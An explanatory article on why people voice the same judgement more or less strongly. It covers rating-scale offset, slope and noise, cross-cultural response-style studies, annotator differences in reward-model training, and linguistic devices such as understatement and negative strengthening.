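# Individual and cultural differences in how strongly people voice approval and disapproval

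## What does it mean to voice the same judgement more or less strongly?

People differ in how strongly they express approval and disapproval, in conversation and on rating scales, and part of that difference is unrelated to how much they approve or disapprove. Survey researchers treat that part as a source of measurement error, and linguists study the words that convey it. Developers of AI systems face the same problem because they train those systems partly on the judgements of large numbers of people.

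Suppose two reviewers, Ruth and Sam, read the same answer to a question about tax law, and both think it is very good, to an equal degree. Ruth writes "not bad" and gives it 6 out of 10. Sam writes "fantastic" and gives it 10. Anyone who sees only the reviews will wrongly conclude that Sam liked the answer far more. Ruth and Sam have the same *underlying evaluation*, meaning how good or bad a person thinks something is. They differ in *voiced strength*, meaning how strongly a person expresses approval or disapproval in words or ratings.

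### Offset, slope and noise

A simple model describes the step from evaluation to expression:

voiced strength = offset + slope × underlying evaluation + noise

The offset is the rating a person gives to something neither good nor bad. The slope is how much the rating changes when the person's underlying evaluation changes by one unit. Noise is whatever leads the same person to rate the same thing differently on another day, such as tiredness or a misread line.

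Small numbers make the parts easier to see. Let an underlying evaluation of 0 stand for a neutral answer, −2 for a poor one, 2 for a decent one and 4 for a very good one. Leaving noise aside, four raters with identical evaluations would then give these ratings out of 10:

| Rater | Offset | Slope | Poor (−2) | Neutral (0) | Decent (2) | Very good (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
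| Higher offset | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Smaller slope | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Larger slope | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

Raising the offset raises every rating by the same amount, so the gaps between answers stay the same. Reducing the slope narrows those gaps. A rater with a smaller slope rates the very good answer lower than the reference rater does and the poor answer higher, whereas a harsh rater would rate both lower. Noise changes individual ratings but not their average. It might turn the reference rater's 9 into an 8 on Monday and a 10 on Thursday.

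Ruth's single 6 could fit more than one of these patterns. She may have an offset of 2 and a slope of 1, which would mean she is severe but separates good from bad as sharply as anyone. Or she may have an offset of 4 and a slope of 0.5, which would mean she is sparing with both praise and blame. Her rating of a neutral answer would show which is true, since the severe Ruth would give it 2 and the sparing Ruth 4. Separating offset from slope therefore takes several ratings from one person and some independent idea of how good the rated things are. From here on, Ruth is the sparing one (offset 4, slope 0.5), and Sam has an offset of 6 and a slope of 1.

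Several fields have arrived at roughly this model under different names. In marketing research, *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity* (Rossi, Gilula and Allenby) gives each respondent "scale and location effects" to allow for people who keep to the middle or one end of a scale. In political science, *Hierarchical Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* describes how to estimate "shift and stretch" parameters for each respondent who places political actors on a scale. For AI training data, *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses an equation of the same form, with an offset and a slope for each rater. Here, *scale heterogeneity* means any difference between people in offset, slope or consistency of choice.

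The straight line is an approximation that fits worst near the ends of the scale. A rater with an offset of 5 and a slope of 1.5 would give the very good answer an 11, but the form stops at 10, so that answer gets the same mark as an excellent one.

### Feeling, expression and consistency

A person whose ratings look emphatic may feel more strongly, so that their evaluation itself lies further from neutral, as when Sam thinks an answer is superb and Ruth thinks it is decent. They may instead express the same evaluation more strongly, with a larger offset or slope moving their rating further up the scale. Consistency is separate from both, since a rater can have little noise however strongly they express their judgements. Ruth might give every very good answer exactly 6 for a year, while Sam's ratings vary between 7 and 10 for answers of the same quality.

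Feeling and expression are hard to tell apart because the model multiplies slope by evaluation, and different pairs of values can give the same product. An evaluation of 4 with a slope of 1 moves the rating four points above the baseline, and so does an evaluation of 2 with a slope of 2. Distinguishing someone who cares twice as much from someone who puts things twice as strongly therefore requires evidence from outside the rating.

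This affects how to read Raj's equation. Nobody can observe a person's underlying evaluation, so Raj uses a score that a computer model assigns to the text, which is the same for everyone. The slope then measures how many points a person's rating changes per unit of that score. A person who cares more about the quality the score tracks will have a steeper slope, but so will a person who likes giving high numbers. The estimated slope therefore reflects both how strongly people feel and how strongly they express it, and a correction that flattens it may remove some of each.

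### Habits with scales and habits with words

Survey researchers have names for the more common habits. *Response biases*, by Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown, defines a *response style* as a systematic tendency to prefer certain answer categories over others, whatever the question is about. For example, people might be asked to rate the statement "This answer is clear" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). A person with an *extreme response style* favours the end points, and ticks 7 for a fairly clear answer and 1 for a fairly muddled one. A person with a *midpoint response style* ticks 4 for both. A person with an *acquiescent response style* tends to agree with statements, and will agree that the answer is clear and then, a page later, that it is confusing.

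These habits affect ratings differently. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, acquiescence raises the average level of agreement, while a midpoint style draws averages towards the centre and reduces the spread. An extreme style increases the spread. In the model, an extreme style looks much like a steep slope that runs into the ends of the scale, and a midpoint style looks much like a shallow slope.

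Acquiescence fits less neatly because it is an offset on agreement, and agreement amounts to approval only when the statement is favourable. An acquiescent person looks like an enthusiast on a form full of favourable statements and like a critic on a form full of complaints. For ratings of other people's work, the nearer match to an offset is what Wetzel and colleagues call *leniency*, a rater's tendency to be generous in all their assessments. The opposite is *severity*. Wetzel and colleagues separate careless answering from response styles, since an inattentive person may show no preference for any category. Much of that carelessness belongs under noise.

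Words offer finer control than a seven-point scale, and speakers adjust voiced strength with a few kinds of device:

- An *intensifier* strengthens the word it modifies, as "very" does in "very clear".
- A *downtoner* weakens the word it modifies, as "slightly" does in "slightly confusing".
- A *hedge* reduces the speaker's commitment to a statement, as "I think" does in "I think the second paragraph is wrong".
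- *Understatement* is wording deliberately weaker than the evaluation it conveys, as when Ruth says "not bad" and means "very good".

Hedges and downtoners can look alike, but a hedge expresses uncertainty about a judgement, while a downtoner makes the judgement milder. Someone who says "I think this is terrible" gives a harsh verdict but allows that they may be mistaken. "This is slightly disappointing" is a mild verdict stated without that allowance. Because "slightly" weakens praise as well as blame, a speaker who uses it everywhere is more like a rater with a small slope, whose ratings change little as their opinion changes, than a lenient rater.

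How strong an understatement sounds depends on the listener. Taken literally, "not bad" only denies that something is bad, which leaves everything from passable to superb open. When Ruth says it, a colleague who has worked with her for years hears high praise, but a stranger may hear indifference. Anyone who puts a number on the phrase will base it on what they take the speaker's habits to be.

### Annotators, reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

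Developers of AI chatbots encounter these differences because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to judge answers instead. An *annotator* is a person whose judgements of AI outputs serve as training or test data. Usually, the annotator reads a question and two candidate answers and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, gives an example in which the question is who the president of South Africa is. The annotator prefers an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change over one that names Jacob Zuma. A large part of the method's appeal is that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

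A *reward model* turns such choices into numbers. Developers often make one by replacing the final layer of an existing language model with one that outputs a single score for each answer. They adjust the model until its scores match the annotators' choices as closely as possible, then use it to train the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator reads the new answers at this stage, so the score is used in place of the annotators' judgement.

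The link between choices and scores is usually the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that an annotator chooses answer A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%; by 2, about 88%; and by 3, about 95%. Fitting uses the same formula to estimate the scores from annotators' choices. If they choose A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the scores that best explain their choices are about 1 apart. Adding 100 to every score would change no probability, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores, not their absolute level.

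A common extension of the same formula accounts for consistency by multiplying the gap by a number for each annotator, which is large for those whose choices follow the scores closely and small for those who choose more erratically. An annotator with a multiplier of 2 who faces a gap of 1 picks the better answer about 88% of the time, as does an annotator with a multiplier of 1 who perceives a gap of 2. Choosing more consistently and feeling more strongly therefore produce the same pattern of choices, much as stronger feeling and stronger expression produce the same ratings.

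A bare choice between A and B gives people almost no way to express how much better they think one is. Ruth's "a bit better" and Sam's "miles better" are both recorded as a vote for A. Other formats allow more expression. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes graded comparisons, in which annotators mark whether A is much better, better, tied, worse or much worse; single scores from 1 to 5; and the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply.

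### Why offsets cancel in a comparison

When one person judges two answers, the offset drops out. Leaving noise aside again, subtract that person's voiced strength for B from the voiced strength for A:

(offset + slope × evaluation of A) − (offset + slope × evaluation of B) = slope × (evaluation of A − evaluation of B)

Let A be the very good answer, with an underlying evaluation of 4, and B the decent one, with 2. Ruth would give them 6 and 5, and Sam would give them 10 and 8. Both prefer A, but Sam rates it two points above B and Ruth only one. Subtracting B's rating from A's cancels each person's baseline, so the remaining difference between Ruth and Sam comes from their slopes.

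Suppose each reviewer scores only one answer. Ruth gives A a 6, and Sam gives B an 8. B, the worse answer, scores two points higher, although both reviewers would have chosen A. In this example, the whole error comes from the reviewers' different baselines, 4 for Ruth and 6 for Sam, because their slopes and evaluations together add two points to each rating.

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) explain in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* that when judges mark pieces of work one at a time, the marks reflect each judge's leniency or severity. When a judge instead decides which of two essays is better, it no longer matters where he or she would have placed either on a scale. The risk in single scores is most obvious where people choose their own scales. Annotators for the dataset in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) could choose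 their own scales and extend them halfway through, so the accompanying notes advise against comparing raw ratings across annotators without some adjustment.

A person's offset cancels only if that person judges both answers and the offset is the same for both. Sam can choose between the answers directly or score them separately, as long as he uses the scale the same way both times. If he is more generous to long answers, that extra generosity doesn't cancel when he compares a long answer with a short one. The difference between two answers is also lost if both get his top score, because subtracting the ratings gives zero even when the answers differ in quality.

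### One score for many people

Developers commonly fit one reward model to the judgements of many annotators without modelling which annotator gave which judgement. This is called *pooling*. With single ratings from Ruth and Sam, averaging their two lines gives an offset of 5 and a slope of 0.75, which predicts an 8 for the very good answer, although Ruth gave it 6 and Sam gave it 10. Raj makes the same objection to pooled reward models in general, that a model fitted to the average rater need not match any actual rater.

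Comparisons remove the offsets but leave differences in slope and consistency, which can change how much each person's judgements count in the pool. Better statistics alone also won't settle what the pooled number should be. Liu and colleagues ask whether to aim for an average over everyone, a separate score for each group or a score for each person. The answer determines whether the gap between Ruth's 6 and Sam's 10 should be removed as an error or kept as information.

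## How much do people and countries differ in their use of rating scales?

People's use of rating scales varies far more within countries than between them. In the studies that report a figure, a person's country or cultural group accounts for 3% to 29% of the variation in how often people choose the ends of a scale. The differences between countries are modest, but they can put countries in the wrong order when their average scores are compared.

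Most researchers measure extreme responding by counting how often a person picks either end of the scale. If Sam answers 20 questions on a seven-point scale and ticks 1 or 7 eight times, he scores 40%. More elaborate measures use the spread of a person's answers, or how evenly they fall across the categories. Peterson, Rhi-Perez and Albaum (2014), in *A Cross-National Comparison of Extreme Response Style Measures*, tried five measures on 6,146 people in 36 countries. The simple count was slightly more reliable than the others and discriminated slightly better. But a high count may reflect strong opinions as well as a habit of choosing the ends of the scale.

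### Differences between countries

East Asians are often said to keep to the middle of a rating scale and Americans to go to the ends. Some of the evidence comes from *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995), which analysed high-school students' answers to 57 questions on seven-point scales. The students included 944 in Sendai, Japan; 1,357 in Taipei; 687 in Edmonton and Calgary, Canada; and 2,174 in the Minneapolis area and Fairfax County, Virginia. Students in Sendai and Taipei chose the midpoint more often than either North American group, and the US students chose the end points more often than the other three groups. However, the differences were small and generally did not affect how the groups' average answers to a question compared.

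Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries, summarised in her *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2022), found clear regional clusters. Respondents in northern and western Europe agreed with statements less readily than those in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Within eastern Europe, Russians and Poles disagreed often and gave few midpoint answers, while Bulgarians and Lithuanians did the reverse.

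Asian countries also differed from one another. Japanese respondents gave the most midpoint answers of all 26 countries and agreed with statements the least. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also gave many midpoint answers and few extreme ones, but they agreed about as often as people elsewhere. Malaysia and India showed nearly the opposite pattern to China, with Taiwan in between. Ethnic Chinese respondents born in Malaysia generally fell between Malays and respondents in China and Hong Kong, so a single country's average can hide differences between groups.

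In both studies, people were answering questions about their own attitudes, so real differences of opinion may account for some of the gaps.

### Thirty fictional people

One way round this problem is to have everyone rate the same things. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) did this in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, with 2,965 university students in 22 samples, three of them from China. The students first rated their own conscientiousness, or roughly how organised, dutiful and self-disciplined they were. They then read short descriptions of 30 fictional people, ranging from very low to very high in conscientiousness, and rated each one.

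Survey researchers call such descriptions *anchoring vignettes*. Because every student rated the same 30 people, no student had more extreme cases to judge than any other. But the method assumes that students in Senegal and Sweden understand each description the same way.

Each scale had five positions between two opposite descriptions, such as "spontaneous, careless, thoughtless" and "cautious, reflective, careful". Mõttus and colleagues left out the neutral middle position and calculated what share of the remaining answers fell at the ends:

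extreme responding = (number of 1s and 5s) / (number of 1s, 2s, 4s and 5s)

The average was 0.64, so when students leaned one way or the other, they chose the end point about two times in three. The habit was fairly consistent. Mõttus and colleagues divided the vignettes into two sets of 15, and students who often chose an end point in one set tended to do so in the other. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, depending on which ends of the scale they compared. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

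Differences between the samples explained 8.2% of the variance in extreme responding and 5.7% of the variance in the use of the neutral position. The remaining variance, more than 90% in both cases, was among students within the same sample.

Students in China had both the lowest average, 0.49 in Hong Kong, and the highest, 0.72 in the north-eastern city of Changchun, so no single figure would describe "Chinese" response style. Wording may explain part of that gap, because the Changchun students used a separate translation. But students in Hong Kong and Beijing used the same Chinese translation, and Beijing's average was still higher, at 0.64, which was also the overall average.

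### Why the correction reordered countries but not people

Extreme responding can raise a group's average as well as its spread. In nearly all the samples, students on average rated themselves above the midpoint for conscientiousness. When most answers are on the favourable side, a habit of choosing end points pushes the average up, so two equally conscientious groups could report different averages. Peterson and colleagues found that extreme responding was related to the variance of an attitude but not to its average, as one would expect if the answers fell on both sides of the midpoint.

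Mõttus and colleagues therefore removed the part of the conscientiousness scores that extreme and neutral responding could predict. This made almost no difference for individual students, whose corrected and original scores correlated at r = 0.98. It changed the ranking of the 22 samples much more. The original and corrected rankings correlated at only rho = 0.68, where 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. Hong Kong rose 11 places and Germany 8, while Malaysia and Changchun each fell 7.

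Both results follow from how this kind of correction works. It fits a line that predicts conscientiousness from response style, then keeps whatever the line fails to predict. The correlation between the original scores and what remains is

√(1 − share of variance that response style explains)

Among individual students, extreme responding and self-rated conscientiousness correlated at 0.20. The share of variance explained was therefore 0.04, and removing it would leave 0.98 of the standard deviation (the square root of 0.96). Among the sample averages, the correlation was 0.70, so the share explained was 0.49 and 0.71 of the standard deviation would remain (the square root of 0.51). That is close to the reported 0.68, which also reflects the correction for neutral responding.

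Averaging explains why the relationship was so much stronger between samples than between individual students. Most of what makes one student more conscientious than another, such as temperament or upbringing, has little to do with how they use a scale. Samples had about 135 students on average, so these differences largely cancel out in each sample's mean. What the students in a sample have in common remains, including any shared habit of answering.

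The samples' averages were also close together, with Switzerland, Estonia, Mauritius, Hong Kong and Germany all between 3.69 and 3.77 on the five-point scale. Individual students' scores had a standard deviation of 0.65. A change of a tenth of a point therefore hardly affects a student's rank among all the students, but it can move a country past several others. So response style is a bigger concern for a company comparing average customer ratings in Hong Kong and Changchun than for one comparing individual customers.

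The correction also weakened a result that had puzzled psychologists, that people in richer countries rate themselves as less conscientious. The correlation between the samples' average conscientiousness and national income per head was −0.71 before the correction and −0.33 after it. With only 22 samples, a correlation of −0.33 could easily be due to chance. This doesn't prove that response style caused the original pattern. Mõttus and colleagues accept that living among very conscientious people might make students rate others more emphatically, and all their measures of conscientiousness depended on ratings.

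### Are East Asians moderate and Americans extreme?

Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016) ran a broader test in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, with 7,122 adults in 33 nations. They divided the participants into 55 cultural groups by region, religion, ethnicity or social status. Participants rated how far they agreed with 19 statements, on topics such as whether people can change and how involved they were with their neighbours. They also read 21 short portraits of people with different values and rated how similar each person was to them. Both scales had six points, and the researchers counted the answers at either end.

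This table sets some of their averages beside those from the 30 vignettes:

| Place | Vignettes: share at the ends (Mõttus and colleagues) | Statements: end points out of 19 (Smith and colleagues) | Portraits: end points out of 21 (Smith and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.59 | 3.0 (Hokkaido), 3.8 (mainland) | 2.6, 3.0 |
| South Korea | 0.56 | – | – |
| Hong Kong | 0.49 | – | – |
| Mainland China | 0.64 (Beijing), 0.72 (Changchun) | 5.3 (east), 4.8 (west) | 3.5, 3.9 |
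| Germany | 0.58 | 4.1 (east), 4.4 (west) | 3.8, 4.6 |
| United States | 0.67 | 5.3 (Colorado), 5.5 (Hispanic) | 5.0, 6.9 |
| All participants | 0.64 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The generalisation holds for Japan, whose averages are below the overall average in all three columns, but less well for mainland China. Chinese participants chose the ends of the scale less often than Americans when they compared themselves with the portraits, but about as often when they rated the statements. Americans were close to the overall average on the vignettes and the statements. They looked extreme in Chen and colleagues' study, which compared them with people from Japan, Taiwan and Canada, but they would look moderate beside people from Burkina Faso or Lebanon. On the vignettes, Germans chose the ends of the scale about as rarely as Japanese students did, so moderation isn't peculiar to East Asia.

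Even where the averages differ, individuals' scores overlap a great deal. For the vignettes, the US average was 0.08 higher than the Japanese average, and the samples' standard deviations were 0.15 and 0.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese student would give more extreme ratings than a randomly chosen American about 37% of the time.

Evidence on how readily Japanese people agree is less consistent than evidence on how often they choose the ends of a scale. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), three groups of listeners each gave 36 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. As in the earlier studies, Japanese listeners chose 1 or 5 less often than the other two groups. But they also gave higher ratings on average, for both favourable and unfavourable descriptions, whereas Harzing found less agreement in Japan than in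 any other country. Describing a piece of music is a different task from agreeing with an opinion. In the simple model's terms, a small slope may carry over from one task to another more reliably than an offset.

Smith and colleagues' results fit that reading. People who often chose the end points of the scale when rating the statements also tended to do so when rating the portraits. The correlation was 0.53 across individuals and 0.83 across cultural groups. For acquiescence, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.11.

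Researchers have often explained national differences by individualism, reasoning that people who value independence feel freer to take a definite position. Comparisons between individuals give this some support. Chen and colleagues found that, within each of their four groups, students who more strongly endorsed individualism used the end points more. In Smith and colleagues' data, people who saw themselves as self-reliant and different from others also used the end points more, but so did people who felt closely connected to others.

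The theory predicts differences between countries less well. Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, expected more extreme answers in individualist countries but found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (−0.29). Extreme answering correlated more strongly with a culture's discomfort with ambiguity (0.64) and hardly at all with national wealth.

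### How much of the variation lies between countries?

The 8.2% that Mõttus and colleagues report is near the bottom of the range. Other researchers have calculated the same kind of figure from larger surveys. In *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, for example, Villar (2009) analysed five years of the International Social Survey Programme, in which people in dozens of countries answer the same questions.

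| Study | Groups | What people rated | Variance in extreme responding between groups | Variance within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Dijk and colleagues | 16 countries | Opinions on five topics | 3–20%, average 11% | 80–97% |
| Mõttus and colleagues | 22 student samples | 30 vignettes | 8% | 92% |
| Villar | 29–42 countries, depending on the year | Opinions on five topics | 12–29% | 71–88% |
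| Smith and colleagues | 55 cultural groups | 19 statements | 26% | 74% |
| Smith and colleagues | 55 cultural groups | 21 portraits | 28% | 72% |

If 8% of the variance lies between countries, the standard deviation of country averages is about 0.3 times the standard deviation among people within a country. At 28%, the ratio is about 0.6. People within a country therefore differ more than country averages do across this range, but at 28% a person's cultural group is useful for predicting how they will answer.

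Studies probably disagree partly because they sampled different groups. Smith and colleagues studied adults from groups that they expected to differ, whereas university students in different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries. In Peru, people in the rural sample gave extreme answers to an average of 6.9 of the 19 statements, compared with 1.7 in the urban sample. That gap may be exaggerated because each sample had fewer than 80 people, but a single average for Peru would have hidden it.

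Differences between countries also depend on the subject of the questions. In the same 16 countries, Van Dijk and colleagues found that country explained 20% of the variance in extreme responding for questions about social inequality, but only 3% for questions about religion. They suspected that countries differ more on subjects that matter more to people personally, and 41 Dutch respondents rated the inequality questions as more relevant to them than the religion questions. The number of end-point answers may therefore reflect strong feelings as well as habits in using the scale. Vignettes avoid some of this problem, which is a reason to trust the 8% more as a measure of response style alone, at least among students.

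The figures for variance within groups show how weakly nationality predicts a person's answers, but they overstate how much of the remaining variation comes from response style. They include real differences of opinion and random noise as well as stable habits. The noise arises because a count based on 20 or 30 answers is a rough measure of one person.

### Languages and answer labels

Part of the difference between countries comes from how the questionnaires are translated. In the English version of the International Social Survey Programme, the options are "strongly agree", "agree", "neither agree nor disagree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree". Some translators have softened the second and fourth options. The Norwegian form has *enig* ("agree") where the Danish one has *delvis enig* ("partly agree"). In the 2002 survey, the Swiss form had *stimme zu* ("agree") for German speakers and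 *plutôt d'accord* ("rather agree") for French speakers.

Suppose Ruth agrees with a statement, but without much passion. She can say so on the Norwegian form, but on the Danish form she has to choose between agreeing partly and agreeing strongly. If she chooses "strongly", a researcher will count her as an extreme responder, even though neither her opinion nor her habits have changed.

Villar found this effect in all five surveys, which ran between 1999 and 2004. It was largest in 2002, when people in countries with softened labels chose the end points for about 49% of their answers on average, compared with 25% elsewhere. It was smallest in 2000, when the figures were 28% and 21%. Depending on the year, softened labels accounted for between 28% and 67% of the variance between countries.

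These percentages may be too high. Only six to eight countries used softened labels in any one year, and nobody assigned the labels at random, so those countries may have differed in other ways. Villar also had to drop some countries when she added the labels to her analysis, and that alone may have reduced the variance between countries. But the effect is in the same direction every year, and a softened middle option gives people an obvious reason to choose the end of the scale instead.

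The language of a questionnaire also affects the answers. In Harzing's 26-country study, people gave more extreme answers to questionnaires in their native language and more midpoint answers to questionnaires in English. Those who knew English better gave more extreme answers. One possible reason is that people are less confident in a foreign language and so avoid committing themselves. A native speaker of Japanese or Polish might therefore seem more moderate when rating a text in English than in their own language.

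A questionnaire's format also affects how people use the scale. According to Harzing's summary of her later work, a seven-point scale produced fewer midpoint and extreme answers than a five-point one, but countries still differed. In another of her studies, students in China, Australia and Germany used the ends more when a scale ran between two opposites, "Australian" and "Chinese", than when it ran from low to high performance. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, also found that differences in response style between nationalities changed with the format.

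A country's position can shift a lot between studies, as Malaysia's did. Malaysian students gave more extreme ratings than average to the vignettes, with a score of 0.69. But the Malaysian adults in Smith and colleagues' study gave extreme answers to only 3 of the 19 statements, which put them fourth from the bottom among the 55 groups. Both the participants and the questions differed, so we can't tell which caused the shift. Either way, a correction for "Malaysian response style" taken from one study could make the results of the other worse.

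### Differences among people in the same country

Personality predicts extreme responding better than culture does, though neither predicts it well. In *Personality, culture and extreme response style*, Klar, Christopher Costello and colleagues (2022) compared ten statistical models on data from 173,075 participants in an online personality project. Models that included personality fitted the answers significantly better than models with cultural values alone. Openness to experience, roughly how curious and imaginative a person is, had the strongest relationship with extreme responding, ahead of age, gender and national income. But every effect was small, and some countries contributed few participants.

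Age, gender and education are even weaker predictors of extreme responding, because their effects change direction from one study to another. In Mõttus and colleagues' study, women gave slightly more extreme ratings than men, and gender explained 2% of the variance. In Smith and colleagues' study, men gave more extreme answers, by about half an item on each questionnaire. Mõttus and colleagues found no significant effect of age among their students, and Smith and colleagues found no consistent effect among adults.

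Villar's five surveys show similar reversals. People with more education chose the end points of the scale more often in 2000 and 2002 and less often in the other three surveys. Ten extra years of schooling changed the share of end points by only one to three percentage points. Women chose the end points less often than men in 2000, 2003 and 2004, but about four percentage points more often in 2002, when the survey was about family life and gender roles. Many of those questions concerned women in particular, so women may simply have had stronger opinions about them.

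Demographic details also do little to predict how people space the steps of a scale. A person might treat the step from 2 to 3 as bigger than the step from 7 to 8. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), about 36% of respondents said they wanted to use the scale with perfectly even steps, and large departures from even steps were rare. A standard set of social and demographic characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation in those departures. An annotator's age or schooling is therefore a poor guide to how they will use a scale, even if it helps predict what they prefer.

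Differences in how readily people choose the ends of a rating scale seem to be nearly universal. In *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) looked for them in PISA, an international study of 15-year-old students that also asks about attitudes, such as anxiety about mathematics. They analysed 1,457 datasets, each with one country's answers to one set of four-option questions in one year. For each dataset, they compared a model in which only a student's attitude affects the answers with several models that add a personal tendency to choose the ends. In all 1,457 cases, the best model included that tendency, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

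This result concerns differences between students and doesn't mean that most of them answer extremely. As Schoenmakers and colleagues note, extreme responding has no natural neutral level, so researchers can detect it only where people differ in it. The richer models may also have done better in some comparisons because the simpler model was wrong in other ways. The data cover only 15-year-olds and scales with four options.

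The effect is large as well as common. In the models that usually fitted best, a student first decides whether to agree or disagree, then how strongly. On average, the tendency to choose the ends of the scale influenced the second decision about as much as the attitude the questions were meant to measure did. Two students who are equally anxious about mathematics may both agree that they worry about it, but whether each ticks "strongly agree" depends largely on how that student uses the scale.

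## How do speakers make praise or criticism sound stronger or weaker?

Speakers adjust how strong praise or criticism sounds by choosing a stronger or weaker word, adding a modifier, or denying the opposite. The effect depends partly on the words' literal meaning, but also on what else the speaker could have said and why they might have avoided saying it.

### From "good" to "not excellent"

Evaluative words form ordered scales, such as "okay", "good" and "excellent". An excellent film is also good, so calling it "good" is literally true. But listeners often infer that a film described as "good" isn't excellent, which linguists call a *scalar inference*. If Sam says the film is good, a listener may reason that "excellent" would have been more informative and just as easy to say. Sam would presumably have used it if he believed it, so he probably doesn't. Because the listener is guessing from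 Sam's choice of word, Sam can add "In fact, it's excellent" without contradicting himself.

People draw this inference much less reliably from "good" than from some other words. Experiments usually present a remark and ask whether the speaker thinks the stronger word doesn't apply. *Scalar inference calculation through the lens of degree estimates* describes a study by van Tiel and colleagues (2016) that tested 43 pairs of words this way. Almost 90% of participants inferred "not all" from "some", but fewer than 40% inferred "not excellent" from "good". Across all the pairs, the rate ranged from 4% to nearly 100%.

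How often people take a weaker adjective to rule out a stronger one depends partly on the adjectives. Gotzner, Solt and Benz (2018) tested 70 pairs in *Scalar Diversity, Negative Strengthening, and Adjectival Semantics*. When a speaker called something cheap, 76% of participants inferred that it wasn't free, but only 22% inferred "not gigantic" from "large" and 14% inferred "not petrified" from "scared". Participants drew the inference more often when the two words were far apart in meaning or when the stronger one marked an end point, as "free" does, and less often when the stronger one was extreme, like "gigantic".

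The wording of the question may also lower the figures. People may take "not excellent" to mean mediocre, and so deny that a speaker who called a film "good" thinks it is not excellent. *Scalar inference calculation through the lens of degree estimates* avoids this problem by having 91 Americans place each description on a scale from 0 to 100, with separate groups rating the weak, strong and negated words. On average, a "good" film got 69, an "excellent" one 89 and a "not excellent" one 32. So "good" suggests something well short of excellent, even though most people won't agree that it means "not excellent".

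### Intensifiers, downtoners, hedges and irony

Speakers can also strengthen or weaken an adjective by adding a modifier. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, tested five modifiers with 49 British and American participants, who each read short scenes. In one, Amy thanks Lisa for baking tips by saying "You've been helpful" or "You've been very helpful", and participants rated how helpful Amy found the tips. From weakest to strongest, the modifiers were "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely", although British and American participants differed over the strength of "quite" and "very".

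The two clearest downtoners, "slightly" and "kind of", weakened favourable words more than unfavourable ones, so "kind of helpful" loses more force than "kind of boring". Other participants in Machino and colleagues' study rated praise with either downtoner as less polite than plain praise. Listeners may infer that the speaker has reservations, since people otherwise have little reason to weaken a compliment.

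Hedges such as "I think" are hard to interpret because people use them both when they are unsure and when they are sure but want to be gentle. Tag questions, such as the one in "It's a bit long, isn't it?", are ambiguous in the same way. Early accounts treated these tags as a sign of low confidence. *Face Management and Negative Strengthening* (Gotzner and Mazzarella, 2021) reviews later research, which found that men used them mainly to express uncertainty, while women tended to use them to ease a conversation or soften a criticism. Anyone who always treats a hedge as doubt will underestimate how firmly some speakers hold their opinions.

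Irony can reverse the apparent judgement. If Sam says "Fantastic" when his train is two hours late, he means that the delay is very bad. A listener on the platform understands him because they both know about the delay, but someone who reads only the word will mistake it for strong praise. Exaggeration overstates a judgement without reversing it. "The worst sandwich in history" is still a complaint, but a milder one than the words suggest.

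### Why "not good" sounds like "bad"

Speakers can also deny the opposite of what they mean, as Ruth does with "not bad". Some things are neither good nor bad, and both "not good" and "not bad" literally describe them. Listeners often take "not good" to mean "bad", which linguists call *negative strengthening*, but they are less likely to take "not bad" to mean "good".

The difference shows up clearly in an experiment by Jeong, Potts and Degen, in *Is the asymmetry in negative strengthening the result of adjectival polarity*. Their 231 participants read remarks containing one of four pairs of opposites (good and bad, fast and slow, long and short, big and small) and marked on a sliding scale what the speaker meant. These are the averages over all four pairs when the first word in each was the desirable one, with 0 as the unfavourable end of the scale and 1 as the favourable end:

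| Wording | Average position |
|---|---|
| It was bad | 0.18 |
| It wasn't good | 0.22 |
| It wasn't bad | about 0.71 |
| It was good | 0.87 |

"It wasn't good" is almost as negative as "it was bad", whereas "it wasn't bad" is clearly favourable, though much weaker than "it was good". A stranger who hears Ruth say "not bad" will therefore probably realise that she liked the answer, but not how much.

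Other studies mostly agree. *Asymmetric inference towards the antonym* (Ruytenbeek, Verheyen and Spector, 2017) found the same asymmetry in two experiments in French. It was larger when the opposite contained a negative prefix, as in "happy" and "unhappy", than when it was a separate word, as in "happy" and "sad". An earlier study by Giora and colleagues found no asymmetry. However, *The polarity asymmetry of negative strengthening* (Mazzarella and Gotzner, 2021) points out that participants in that study rated "ugly" and "not pretty" side by side on the same scale, which may have encouraged them to score the two differently.

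### Politeness and the protection of face

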